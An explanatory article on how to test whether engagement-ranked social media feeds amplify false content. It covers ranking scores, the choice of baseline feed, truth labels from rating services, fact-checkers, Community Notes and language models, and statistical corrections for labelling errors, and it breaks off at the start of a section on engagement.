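# How to test whether engagement-ranked feeds amplify false content

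## What does an engagement-ranked feed optimise, and what would it mean for it to amplify false content?

A social media feed is the list of posts a user sees on opening an app such as Facebook, X (formerly Twitter) or TikTok. Early feeds put the newest post first. Most large platforms now rank posts using software that predicts how likely a user is to react to each available post. The reaction could be liking, replying, sharing, clicking or watching for a while, and the software puts the posts with the highest predictions at the top. These recorded reactions are called engagement. Twitter began ranking its timeline in 2016, and TikTok's main feed is almost purely algorithmic.

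Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the poster's intention. Critics often say that engagement-ranked feeds amplify it. In 2021, US Representatives Anna Eshoo and Tom Malinowski introduced a bill to make companies liable if their algorithms amplify misinformation that leads to offline violence. Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* (2023) that the bill contained no technical definition of amplification. Nobody can test whether a feed amplifies misinformation without a definition, and reasonable definitions can give opposite answers for the same feed.

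### How a feed orders posts

*Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, explains plainly how engagement-ranked feeds work. The platforms' own documents broadly match his account.

The system first gathers candidate posts. It cannot score every post for every user in the time a page takes to load, so a quick first pass narrows the pool. A post excluded at this stage cannot appear in the feed, however engaging it would have been. For posts from a user's own connections, Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* (2026) describes a pool of everything shared by friends, followed Pages and joined groups, except posts flagged for breaking the rules. A lightweight model then keeps about 500. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026), X assembles roughly 1,500 candidates per request,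 about half from accounts the user follows and the rest from accounts they don't.

Next, a larger model estimates the probability that the user will like each candidate post, reply to it, share it, watch its video, or react badly, for instance by asking to see fewer posts like it. Narayanan summarises the logic as predicting engagement from how similar users engaged with similar posts. The predictions rely mostly on past behaviour. Meta says Facebook's ranking system has over 100 prediction models, a few of which use surveys asking whether a post was worth the reader's time.

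The platform then combines the predictions into a ranking score, usually by adding them up:

S = Σₖ wₖpₖ

Here pₖ is the predicted probability of reaction type k and wₖ is the weight the platform attaches to that reaction. Li and Gao stress that the two ingredients differ in kind. The probabilities are forecasts, which can be accurate or inaccurate, whereas the weights are a judgement by the platform about what each reaction is worth. (X has published its weights, and changed them in 2026 while keeping the additive form.)

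Take two invented posts about a town's water supply. Post A is a dull, correct notice that the water has passed its tests. Post B is a false rumour that the council has poisoned the water.

| Reaction | Weight | Post A (true) | Post B (false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Share | 2 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Reply | 10 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| **Score S** | | **0.26** | **0.42** |

Post B, the rumour, ranks higher even though only half as many people would like it, because people argue with it and replies carry a large weight. If the reply weight were cut to 1, Post B would rank lower, with 0.15 against 0.17. Neither calculation takes into account whether a post is true, so with the original weight Post B would still have scored 0.42 if the council really had poisoned the water and the predicted reactions had stayed the same.

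Filtering can take accuracy into account. Meta predicts whether a post is problematic and should get less distribution, and one signal it lists is whether a fact-checking partner has rated the content false. If such a demotion halved the rumour's score to 0.21, the rumour would rank below the notice. Other rules space out posts from the same Page, and recommended posts and ads are added late in the process. Treating filtering as the last step is a simplification, since Meta removes some posts before it scores any and demotes others along the way.

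### Proxy and target

A proxy is a quantity that people measure or optimise because the thing they care about, the target, is hard to measure. A platform's target might be advertising revenue, or users who keep coming back. Narayanan says platforms rely on engagement because no good method connects a single ranking decision to such distant goals, whereas they can see immediately whether a user reacted to each post in a feed. The proxy seems to serve the companies reasonably well. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) reports that in experiments, users with engagement-ranked feeds consistently show substantially higher long-run retention and spend more time on the platform than users with unranked feeds.

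That commercial result leaves open how well engagement measures what readers want. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) gives reasons for doubt, since people reply to posts that make them angry and click on posts to find out what they are about. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a more recent study in which X's main feed treated outrage as interest. Milli and her co-authors modelled a post's value to its reader as a hidden variable, with each reaction as partial evidence of it, and tied it to one unusually clear signal, a click on Twitter's "See less often" button. In their model, a retweet was better evidence of value than a reply, and a reply was better evidence than a click. They chose not to evaluate the model by engagement because, if engagement and value differ, a rise in engagement doesn't show that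 value rose too.

The same reasoning applies more strongly to accuracy. People can sincerely value a false post, so even a perfect measure of value would not measure accuracy, and engagement is only an imperfect measure of value.

None of this requires anybody at the platform to want falsehoods to spread. The software looks for patterns in behaviour and has no common sense to check them against. Narayanan's example is the online advertisement featuring earwax or toenail fungus. So few people click on any advertisement that if 0.1% click on a revolting one out of morbid curiosity, the system counts it a success, and more such advertisements follow without anyone having set out to disgust the public. A false rumour could rise in the same way, if it draws more of the reactions that carry weight. If accurate posts drew more of them, the same formula would favour accuracy. Which of the two happens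 is an empirical matter. (The innocence has a limit, of course: once a company has measured such an effect, leaving the weights alone is a decision.)

### Prevalence, exposure, engagement and amplification

People often use the terms exposure, prevalence and engagement interchangeably, but they are different measures. Suppose users with a ranked feed each see 1,000 posts a week, and 30 of those come from low-credibility sources, which are websites or accounts that raters have judged to publish false or misleading content repeatedly. (Not every post by such a source is false.) Exposure to low-credibility posts is then 30 views per user per week. Prevalence, the share of all views that go to such posts, is 3%. If the average user likes one of the 30 and replies to another, engagement with them is two reactions per user per week.

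Amplification needs a second feed. Let a comparable group use a baseline feed, say the same accounts' posts in order of time, and see 600 posts a week, of which 12 come from low-credibility sources. Prevalence there is 2%. The amplification ratio is the share of exposure in the ranked feed divided by the share in the baseline feed:

3% ÷ 2% = 1.5

In absolute terms, however, exposure rose 2.5 times, from 12 views to 30. Both figures are correct, but they differ because users of the ranked feed scroll for longer, as Cunningham's summary of the experiments suggests they would. The ratio of shares excludes the extra scrolling and measures only the change in the mix of content. Somebody worried about total harm may well prefer the 2.5, or no ratio at all. Lum and Lazovich argue that any exposure to overtly harmful content is undesirable, and suggest tracking views of it without a baseline.

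Since shares add up to 100%, they cannot all rise. When low-credibility posts go from 2% to 3%, everything else goes from 98% to 97%, a ratio of about 0.99. Not every published measure has this constraint. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) measures reach, the number of people who encountered a tweet from a given set, rather than a count or share of views. When Twitter introduced ranking, it kept a random 1% of its users on a chronological timeline. The paper divides a set's reach in the ranked group by its reach in the chronological group, adjusts for group size, and scales the result so that 0% means equal reach and 50% means a ratio of 1.5. Every major party studied could therefore score above 0% at once, and all of them did, some above 200%.

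Huszár and colleagues also found that the result depends on whether accounts are grouped before amplification is measured. When they grouped politicians by party, the mainstream right got more amplification than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. When they measured each politician separately, they detected no association between amplification and party. They explain that the two results are compatible because different politicians can reach overlapping audiences. A study of low-credibility sources also has to choose whether to measure amplification for the whole group or for each source.

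Engagement causes the most confusion because it is the easiest of the four quantities to count from outside. Science Feedback's *EU Disinfo Lab webinar* presents separate indicators from SIMODS, a European monitoring project the organisation leads. One is prevalence weighted by exposure, and another is a "misinformation premium", the extra engagement per follower that repeat misinformers receive. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* also reports them separately. A large premium is compatible with amplification but does not establish it. The accounts may have keener followers, or the platform may be showing their posts to many people who don't follow them, and a count of likes cannot distinguish between these explanations.

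*Making Amplification Measurable* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) recommends counting views because users have little control over which posts they are shown, so views reflect the algorithm more directly than reactions do. It defines relative algorithmic amplification as a change in distribution under one algorithm compared with another, "holding user behavior constant". This condition is hard to meet because users learn how a feed works and posters adapt their style to it. In some experiments the adjustment took three to six months. A ratio measured in the first week may be quite different from one measured after a year, so reports should state when it was measured.

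### The choice of baseline

Seth Lazar, in *Lecture II* (2024), points out that amplification presupposes a baseline, and asks whether every post on a platform is amplified compared with how it would fare on a private server. Stray and colleagues likewise hold that no baseline is neutral. This would make the ratio useless if it were supposed to have one true value, but it is less of a problem if each baseline is used to answer a different question. The table keeps the ranked feed at 3% and varies the baseline. All the percentages are invented.

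| Baseline feed | Low-credibility share | Ratio | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed accounts, newest first | 2% | 1.5 | What would change if the platform stopped ranking and stopped adding strangers' posts? |
| Followed accounts only, still ranked | 2.5% | 1.2 | How much do strangers' posts add? |
| Random draw from all public posts | 4% | 0.75 | Do low-credibility posts get more than their share of what people publish? |
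| Ranked, misinformation filters removed | 5% | 0.6 | How much do the filters hold back? |

With these numbers, a critic could correctly say that the feed amplifies low-credibility posts by 50%, and the platform could correctly reply that the feed reduces them by 40%, because they are using different baselines.

Compared with a chronological feed, an engagement-ranked feed both ranks the posts from followed accounts and adds posts from strangers. A ranked feed of only followed accounts helps separate the two effects. Ranking raises the share from 2% to 2.5%, a factor of 1.25, and adding strangers' posts raises it from 2.5% to 3%, a factor of 1.2. Multiplied together, these give the overall factor of 1.5. If most of the increase came from strangers' posts, changing the weights in the ranking score might be the wrong remedy.

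A test that uses an unfiltered feed has to specify which filters are off. Switching off only the demotions based on fact-checks is a much smaller change than also restoring posts that the platform removes outright. Both changes need the platform's cooperation, since outsiders cannot turn these filters off. The content of a random feed depends on the pool it is drawn from. If the pool is everything on the platform, the feed will include a great deal that any given user would never have chosen to see.

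The usual baselines make little sense on some services. *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2022) notes that a chronological list of every new video on YouTube would be useless. An alternative is to take the baseline from the feed itself. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) describes test accounts with set interests and uses as its baseline the share of videos matching those interests before the feed had noticeably adapted to the accounts. This isolates the effect of personalisation, but it can't detect any bias already present in what the feed shows new users.

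Most studies of X and Facebook settle for the chronological feed as a baseline, because both platforms still let users switch to it. For example, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) used 1,120 AI-controlled accounts on X to compare its ranked For You feed with its newest-first Following feed. It looked at toxic, polarising and political posts rather than false ones.

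A chronological feed has biases too, most obviously towards accounts that post often. If a user follows ten accounts, and nine post once a day while the tenth posts eleven times, the tenth supplies 11 of the day's 20 posts, or 55% of the feed, regardless of quality. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) apply the same rule to a random feed: an account's chance of getting a view equals its share of all posts. When they fitted a more general model to Italian political and news tweets from 2018 to 2022, an account's visibility on the real platform grew with its posting, but less than proportionally. They had to infer views from retweets, so this is an estimate. If it is right, ranking on Twitter reduced the advantage of prolific accounts, and a low-credibility source that posts all day would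 do surprisingly well under the chronological baseline. Its amplification ratio could fall below 1 even while the ranking score favoured its most provocative posts.

According to *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026), new messages in a newest-first feed can be expected to displace older ones regardless of quality. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) describes spam as a weakness of X's chronological timeline but not of its engagement-based one.

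A chronological baseline can also reflect past ranking, because people choose whom to follow partly from what earlier versions of the ranked feed showed them. Lum and Lazovich simulated 100 accounts with identical distributions of interests, some of which the algorithm boosted arbitrarily. Users followed each account they saw with a probability of 5%. After 50 rounds, the boosted accounts had so many followers that they also filled the chronological feed, and the measured ratio was 1, meaning no amplification, however large the boost. When earlier boosting had not shaped whom users followed, the same comparison correctly detected a large boost, at about four times the baseline exposure. The simulation is deliberately crude, since real people don't follow accounts at random, but it shows fairly clearly that a chronological baseline will tend to understate amplification where ranking has long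 favoured a type of source. Contact between users can also lead to underestimates. Huszár and colleagues note that their chronological group saw posts that users of the ranked feed had shared, and that their figures therefore probably understate the true effect.

### From ranking score to truth

A ratio of 1.5 shows that two feeds differ, but engagement may not be the reason. For example, low-credibility accounts may post at night, when few of their followers are awake. A newest-first feed would then have pushed their posts far down by morning, and almost any other ordering would bring them back up. Attributing the difference to engagement requires testing how ranking score relates to exposure, exposure to engagement, and engagement to truth.

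A ranking score only determines the order of posts, so doubling every score in a feed would change nothing. When X's code showed that the platform multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, Narayanan warned in a separate essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute against reading this as two to four times the reach, which depends on the user, the post and the feedback between them. Small changes can also have large effects. In his simplified simulation, making users 10% less likely to see a post hardly altered its spread, while a 20% reduction cut its reach tenfold.

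Engagement affects where a feed places a post, and placement affects how much engagement the post gets. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 participants screenshots of Reddit's popular feed, rotating the same ten posts through different positions. Moving a post from the top to ranks six to ten lowered the odds that a participant would pick it by about 40%, but did not significantly change ratings of its trustworthiness. So the number of reactions to a post depends partly on where the platform put it, and a feed that ranks by past popularity can reinforce its own earlier rankings.

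That complicates the step from engagement to truth, which depends on whether false posts draw more of the heavily weighted reactions than true posts with the same exposure. The water example assumed they do, since its invented numbers made a reply to the rumour three times as likely as a reply to the notice. If false posts on real feeds don't draw more of these reactions, the additive score won't favour them, and a ratio above 1 must come from something else, such as the pool of candidate posts or the habits of the accounts in the baseline.

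## How is "false" turned into a label that a feed can be checked against?

Testing whether false posts draw more engagement, or whether a feed shows more of them, requires truth labels, which are judgements of whether a particular claim, post or source is accurate. Researchers usually get at least some of these labels from rating companies, fact-checkers, platform users and, lately, language models (the AI systems behind chatbots). All of these suppliers make mistakes, and because false posts are a small part of most people's feeds, even a low error rate can badly distort an amplification ratio.

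### Claims, posts and sources

If a fact-checker rates the invented rumour that the council has poisoned the town's water as false, that rating applies to every post that repeats the claim. Somebody still has to find those posts, and some will paraphrase the claim, speak it in a video or quote it to mock it. Claim labels also miss posts that mislead with true statements. A headline saying that a healthy man died two weeks after a vaccination can be accurate and still lead readers to believe that the vaccine killed him.

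A person who labels a whole post can consider its picture, its caption and what it omits. But the work is slow, and one post may mix true and false claims. Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) object in *CommunityFact* that a single verdict on such a post hides which claim was wrong.

Labelling the source takes much less work, because one rating of a website covers every post that links to it. But an accurate article on a poor site then counts as low-credibility, and a false one in a good newspaper counts as reliable. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* that poor sites often reprint stories from news agencies such as the Associated Press. Posts without a link get no label. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* covers seven platforms by searching for links to rated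 websites. It leaves out YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Facebook, where researchers could not collect individual users' posts.

Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, in an article republished by the University of Technology Sydney, describes how much a source label can miss. A study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election counted a source as untrustworthy once Meta's fact-checking partners had flagged it twice. Those partners published roughly 300 US fact-checks in January 2020, and matching software applied such verdicts to about 180 million pieces of content over the year. Anything they didn't flag counted as trustworthy. COVID vaccines are the only subject for which anyone has estimated the gap, and the misleading vaccine material that nobody flagged had about 46 times the total impact of the material that fact-checkers flagged.

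### Ratings of websites

Studies in this area often take their source labels from NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) or the Iffy index. NewsGuard is a company whose journalists score news sites from 0 to 100, and sites below 60 count as unreliable. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* describes NewsGuard's nine criteria, which include whether a site publishes false content and whether it corrects errors. MBFC uses a 10-point scale on which a score of 7 or more means low or very low factual reporting. The Iffy index lists only sites that its compilers consider unreliable. NewsGuard covers the most sources, more than 35,000 according to the company's *News Reliability Ratings*.

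Lin and colleagues compared these three with three other sets of expert ratings, covering 11,520 websites in all. Every pair of sets was positively correlated, with coefficients from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The raters broadly agree on how sites rank, but they agree much less on the cutoff below which a site counts as unreliable. A study of prevalence has to choose such a cutoff.

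Whether a link counts as low-credibility can depend on who rates the outlet. After Lin and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, Fox News scored 0.57 with NewsGuard, 0.58 with MBFC and 0.61 with Ad Fontes Media. Applying NewsGuard's cut-off of 0.60 to all three would make every Fox News link low-credibility under NewsGuard and MBFC but reliable under Ad Fontes. Because Fox News is so large, the choice of rater could easily change the measured prevalence of low-credibility links by more than any ranking algorithm does.

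A list of bad sites can omit unreliable ones, and a researcher who treats unlisted sites as reliable would give those the top score. Iffy, for example, did not list whatdoesitmean, which a panel of professional fact-checkers scored 0.00 and MBFC scored 0.11.

Lin and colleagues combined the sets of ratings into one score per site, which reduces the effect of any single rater's quirks but keeps any biases the raters share. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* extends the approach to 24,000 sites in more than 100 countries. A study should still report its ratio under several cut-offs.

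### Fact-checkers and panels of laypeople

Professional fact-checkers research individual claims and publish a verdict with their evidence. The American site PolitiFact uses six grades, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) collected PolitiFact's whole archive from 2007 to October 2024, which contained 25,224 claims, or about four a day.

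How much fact-checkers agree depends on what they are checking. Fetzer (2023), in *Fact checkers tend to agree on validity of news claims, researchers say*, reported that Penn State researchers found general agreement among four organisations, including Snopes and PolitiFact. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) found less agreement. Three professional fact-checkers researched the same 207 articles, which Facebook's systems had picked out as candidates for checking. All three gave the same verdict on 49.3% of the articles, two agreed on 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7%. The accuracy scores they gave correlated at 0.62 on average, and at 0.56 for political articles. Perhaps organisations that choose their own claims pick ones they can settle, whereas Facebook's selection included articles that were harder to judge. A feed also contains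 material that is hard to judge, so the lower figures are probably the better guide for an audit.

Allen and colleagues also asked 1,128 American laypeople to rate the articles from the headline and opening sentence alone. Individual laypeople's ratings were unreliable, but averaging them produced reliable ones. When the publisher's name was shown, the average rating from a politically balanced group of eight laypeople correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, not significantly below the 0.62 correlation among the fact-checkers themselves. With 22 laypeople, the correlation was 0.66. This comparison slightly favors the crowd, because the average of three fact-checkers is less erratic than any one fact-checker's ratings. A crowd of 26 would rate a true article higher than a not-true one 86% of the time. The crowd did considerably worse on articles the three fact-checkers had disagreed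 about.

Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox* objects to comparing crowd ratings of news with a crowd's guesses of an ox's weight, because people who write false stories try to make them credible, while an ox doesn't disguise its weight. The objection has some force for a panel that reads only headlines. It matters less for labels that researchers collect after the event and never publish, because nobody can tailor a story to fool a panel they don't know about. It would matter much more if a platform used crowd ratings to rank its feed.

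### Community Notes

On X, volunteers can propose a short, sourced note on a post they think is misleading. Others rate the note, and X displays it only if raters who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, explain that X's algorithm infers each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, and that in practice the inferred viewpoint closely tracks political leaning. Approval from raters with opposing viewpoints raises a note's score more than the same amount of approval from one side.

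The algorithm therefore measures agreement across viewpoints, and accuracy only indirectly. Still, a displayed note is a fairly good sign that a post is wrong. Singh and colleagues turned notes that raters had found helpful into 15,992 standalone claims, each labelled true or false according to the note. In an audit, independent judgements matched the label in 90.3% of cases. Some mismatches arose because the extracted claim went further than the post had. Others concerned questions on which reasonable people differ, such as the status of Kashmir.

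The absence of a note is much weaker evidence that a post is accurate than a note is that a post is misleading. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, a March 2026 opinion from the body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, collects the research on X. Between January 2021 and January 2025, only 8.3% of proposed notes were rated helpful, after an average delay of 26 hours, and 87.7% were still waiting for more ratings. Another analysis put the average delay at 65.7 hours. X never showed the note for 74% of misleading posts that had an accurate one waiting. A researcher can reasonably treat posts with notes as misleading, but would be seriously wrong to treat all the others as accurate.

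### The supply of labels since 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace third-party fact-checking in the United States with its own Community Notes, and the fact-checking stopped that April. Researchers lost a source of professional verdicts on particular posts. The feed also changed, because Meta doesn't demote posts for receiving a note, as it did when fact-checkers rated them "false".

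In its March 2026 opinion, the Oversight Board expressed serious doubts about notes as the main answer to harmful misinformation, citing delays, the small number published and their dependence on outside sources, including fact-checkers. It recommended keeping notes out of countries in crisis or with a history of large disinformation networks. Rizoiu writes that the Board judged notes inadequate as a substitute for fact-checking. That goes further than the opinion, in which the Board did not compare the two programmes or assess how well notes had worked in the United States. In *Community Notes PAO*, Meta said in June that it would implement the Board's recommendation in part.

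In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries, as a step towards ending fact-checking there. The Board then did call notes an inadequate replacement, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). (The report came from the news agency AFP, which is one of Meta's fact-checking partners.)

The number of Community Notes doesn't show how well they replace fact-checks. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, calculates from Meta's figures that 1.4 million contributors had produced about 0.036 published notes each. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on 3.0% of Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had debunked since April 2025, compared with 20.5% on X. Meta replied that it now labels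 twice as many posts a day as the old US programme did. Both can be true if contributors write about different posts from those fact-checkers would choose. Anyone tracking labelled falsehoods on Facebook from 2024 to 2026 would therefore see a break in April 2025, whether or not the amount of false content changed.

### Language models as labellers

Language models are cheap enough to label far more posts than any team of fact-checkers could. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) used a GPT model to measure how misleading users' posts were before and after a note corrected those users. The accounts had published 11.9 million posts.

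A model's accuracy depends heavily on the evidence it can consult. DeVerna and colleagues asked 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 to grade thousands of PolitiFact claims on the six-point scale. They scored the models by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and mistaken uses of each grade. Standard models working from memory scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, and summaries of PolitiFact's articles raised the best model's score to 0.90. Each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, so the 0.90 shows only that a model can find and apply a judgement that a professional has already made.

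Singh and colleagues set the easier task of calling a claim true or false and tested somewhat newer models. The best, Grok-4.3, scored 53.9 out of 100 without web search and 83.8 with it. Some of the remaining errors are probably due to wrong labels in the benchmark, since about a tenth of its labels differed from independent judgement. *@Grok Is This True?*, a working paper by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, compared chatbots' public replies on X in 2025 with human fact-checkers' judgements of 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Agreement rates for versions of Grok that the researchers queried directly did not differ significantly from that 64.0%. Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores are better read as a lower bound on what current models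 can do.

New claims are still hard to label because the evidence may not exist yet. In February 2026 the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact began putting claims to several chatbots just before publishing its own articles, and found multiple errors, some of them about war footage. To avoid this problem, an auditor can label the posts weeks later, but needs to save them at once because authors often delete posts that receive a note.

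Agreement between models is a poor substitute for checking their labels against human ones. In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), an audit of TikTok searches about breast cancer, two models agreed on 96% of 386 items. On the 50 items that humans had also labelled, the models made largely the same mistakes and missed about a third of the misinformation.

*Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) illustrates the opposite problem, false alarms. Its two chosen models each caught 98% of the cancer misinformation in a human-labelled test set. In the full collection of Reddit posts, one model flagged 2.19% and the other 2.75%, but only 1.29% were flagged by both. If each model also caught 98% of the misinformation in the full collection, then both flagged nearly all of it, and nearly all the posts flagged by only one model must be false alarms. That would make at least 41% of one model's flags wrong,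 and at least 53% of the other's. Otherwise, the 98% rate did not hold outside the test set, which would be no less of a problem.

Notes and machine labels are also becoming harder to separate. Li and Bakker ran an AI system that wrote 1,614 notes on X, and raters across the political spectrum judged them more helpful than human notes on the same posts. By January 2026, AI was writing about 18% of the notes rated helpful, according to Indicator's *Grok, is this true?*. A researcher who validates a language model against recent notes may be partly comparing one model with another.

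### Who decides what gets checked

Meta asks its fact-checking partners to prioritize claims that are "timely, trending and consequential". This is a sensible use of scarce staff, but it biases a simple comparison of engagement. Suppose there are 100 false posts and 100 true posts, and in each group ten posts get 1,000 shares and ninety get 10. Both groups average 109 shares. If fact-checkers examine only the ten false posts that went viral, posts labeled "false" average 1,000 shares, while all the others, including the ninety unchecked false posts, average about 62. False posts then appear to get about 16 times as many shares as the rest, entirely because of which posts were checked.

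Community Notes have the same weakness in a less obvious form. Meta shows contributors the proposed notes on recent, widely viewed posts first. According to Li and Bakker, the scoring formula also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero, however good the notes are. A false post that hardly anyone sees is therefore unlikely to get a label.

Labels can also reduce the engagement that researchers want to measure. Chuai and colleagues cite several studies in which reposting fell substantially once a note appeared. A study that counts all the shares a noted post received will therefore understate how attractive the post was. Selecting viral posts causes an error in the opposite direction, but the two errors may not cancel out.

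The remedy is to draw posts at random from what people were shown, regardless of engagement, and label every post in the sample. In SIMODS, human annotators label posts directly. Source ratings also largely avoid the problem, since a site gets its rating before any particular post spreads.

### The charge of political bias

Allen and colleagues cite a survey in which 70% of Republicans and 50% of all Americans said fact-checkers are biased. This distrust is a problem for a platform that wants users to heed its labels, but it doesn't mean the labels are wrong.

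Laypeople who preferred the Democratic Party agreed with the fact-checkers more often, which is better evidence for bias. DeVerna and colleagues found that the sources GPT models cited when checking claims leaned left but had high reliability ratings. The researchers could not tell whether this reflected bias in the models or a real correlation between news outlets' accuracy and political leaning. Lin and colleagues recorded the Iffy index as including Fox News and Breitbart but not the left-wing sites Common Dreams and Raw Story.

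On the other side, the professional fact-checkers in the same comparison scored Common Dreams at 0.03 and Raw Story at 0.10, both below Breitbart at 0.18. Politically balanced crowds agreed with professional verdicts as closely on political articles as on others. *@Grok Is This True?* reports that both chatbots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often, as earlier studies with professionals and crowds had found. The chatbots add little independent support, since such models often cite fact-checkers. The balanced crowds are stronger evidence, because half their members had no partisan reason to agree with the professionals. But they judged only articles that Facebook had selected, so their ratings cannot show that the selection was fair.

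Biased labels would distort a test of amplification most if the ranking also favoured one political side. Huszár and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking favoured the mainstream right in most of the countries they studied. If a rating set wrongly marked accurate right-leaning outlets as unreliable, that political tilt would look like amplification of misinformation. Computing the ratio separately for left-leaning and right-leaning sources would largely expose the error.

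Allen and colleagues reject source ratings for reasons unrelated to political party. They consider the ratings too coarse to classify articles, and add that laypeople rate publishers mostly by familiarity, which penalises accurate outlets that are new or small. Lin and colleagues accept the loss of precision because they see no other way to measure at scale. Much of the dispute goes away if a study claims only what its labels support. Source ratings can show that a feed amplifies low-credibility sources, but researchers need labels on individual posts to show that it amplifies false posts.

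### What labelling errors do to the ratio

Two numbers describe a labeller's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of false posts that it flags, and specificity is the share of accurate posts that it leaves alone. For example, a labeller with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98 could be applied to a ranked feed where 3% of views go to false posts and a baseline feed where 2% do.

| Feed | True share | False posts flagged | Accurate posts flagged | Measured share |
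|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked | 3% | 2.40% | 1.94% | 4.34% |
| Baseline | 2% | 1.60% | 1.96% | 3.56% |
| **Ratio** | **1.5** | | | **1.22** |

More than half of the apparent amplification has disappeared because the labeller flags some accurate posts as false. These false alarms add nearly the same amount to both feeds' measured shares, which pulls the ratio towards 1. The false posts that the labeller misses don't explain the drop. With no false alarms, the measured shares would be 2.4% and 1.6%, and the ratio would still be 1.5.

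If the error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true share p:

p = (observed + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.0434 − 0.02) ÷ 0.78 = 0.03 for the ranked feed and (0.0356 − 0.02) ÷ 0.78 = 0.02 for the baseline, which restores the ratio of 1.5.

The formula needs an accurate figure for specificity, which a small validation set can't provide. Telling 0.98 from 0.97 with any confidence takes about 3,000 accurate posts. The formula also assumes that the labeller errs at the same rate in both feeds. Suppose the true share of false posts is 2% in both, so nothing is amplified, but the ranked feed contains more heated, accurate posts that the labeller mistakes for false ones. Specificity is 0.98 in the baseline and 0.97 in the ranked feed. The measured shares are then 3.56% and 4.54%, a ratio of 1.28. Correcting both with a specificity of 0.98 gives 2%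 and 3.26%, which raises the ratio to 1.63 when the true ratio is 1. This could well happen with language models. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, found that models associate credibility with particular features of language, and a feed that ranks by engagement may favour some of those features.

### Correcting a machine with a small expert sample

A safer approach measures the machine's errors separately in each feed. The machine labels everything, experts label a random sample, and the difference between them in the sample corrects the total:

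estimated share = machine's share in the whole feed + (experts' share in the sample − machine's share in the sample)

Suppose the machine flags 4.54% of 100,000 views in the ranked feed. Experts examine a random 2,000 of the 100,000 views and judge 41 false (2.05%), while the machine had flagged 92 of the same 2,000 (4.60%). The estimated share of false views in the feed is 4.54 + 2.05 − 4.60 = 1.99%. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. It needs no assumption about the machine's sensitivity or specificity, and it is right on average however inaccurate the machine is.

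A bad machine makes the estimate less precise. In this example, the result would typically be off by about 0.40 percentage points by chance, compared with about 0.31 using the 2,000 expert labels alone. The error is larger because the machine's false alarms outnumber the posts that really are false. A refined version of the method gives the machine's labels less weight, here about a third, and reduces the error to 0.27, which is a modest improvement over the expert labels alone given that it uses 100,000 machine labels.

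Choosing more carefully what the experts see helps further. Design-based supervised learning allows researchers to sample some kinds of post more heavily, as long as they record each post's chance of selection. Every post that the experts examine gets an adjusted label:

adjusted label = machine label + (expert label − machine label) ÷ chance of selection

Here 1 means false and 0 means accurate, and posts the experts never see keep the machine's label. If experts examine 1,000 of the 4,540 flagged views and 1,000 of the rest, a flagged view that turns out to be accurate gets about −3.5, and a false one that the machine missed gets about 95. These values are not meaningful for a single post, but their average is an unbiased estimate of the true share. Researchers can also use them in further analysis, for example to test whether posts nearer the top of a feed are more often false. The typical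 error falls to about 0.21 points.

Each feed needs its own sample of expert labels. With 2,000 labels per feed, a true ratio of 1.5 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.2 to 1.9, which is narrow enough to detect amplification but too wide to measure it precisely. Both methods also assume the experts are always right. When three professionals researched the same articles, they all agreed on only about half of them. No formula can remove that disagreement, but an audit can have several experts label each post and report two ratios, one for posts that most of them call false and one for posts that all of them call false.

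## Do false or unreliable posts earn more engagement?

In most comparisons of posts with truth labels, false or unreliable posts received more reactions, by anywhere from 7% to more than tenfold. Much of that range comes from whether researchers compared individual stories, posts by the same user, or whole accounts.

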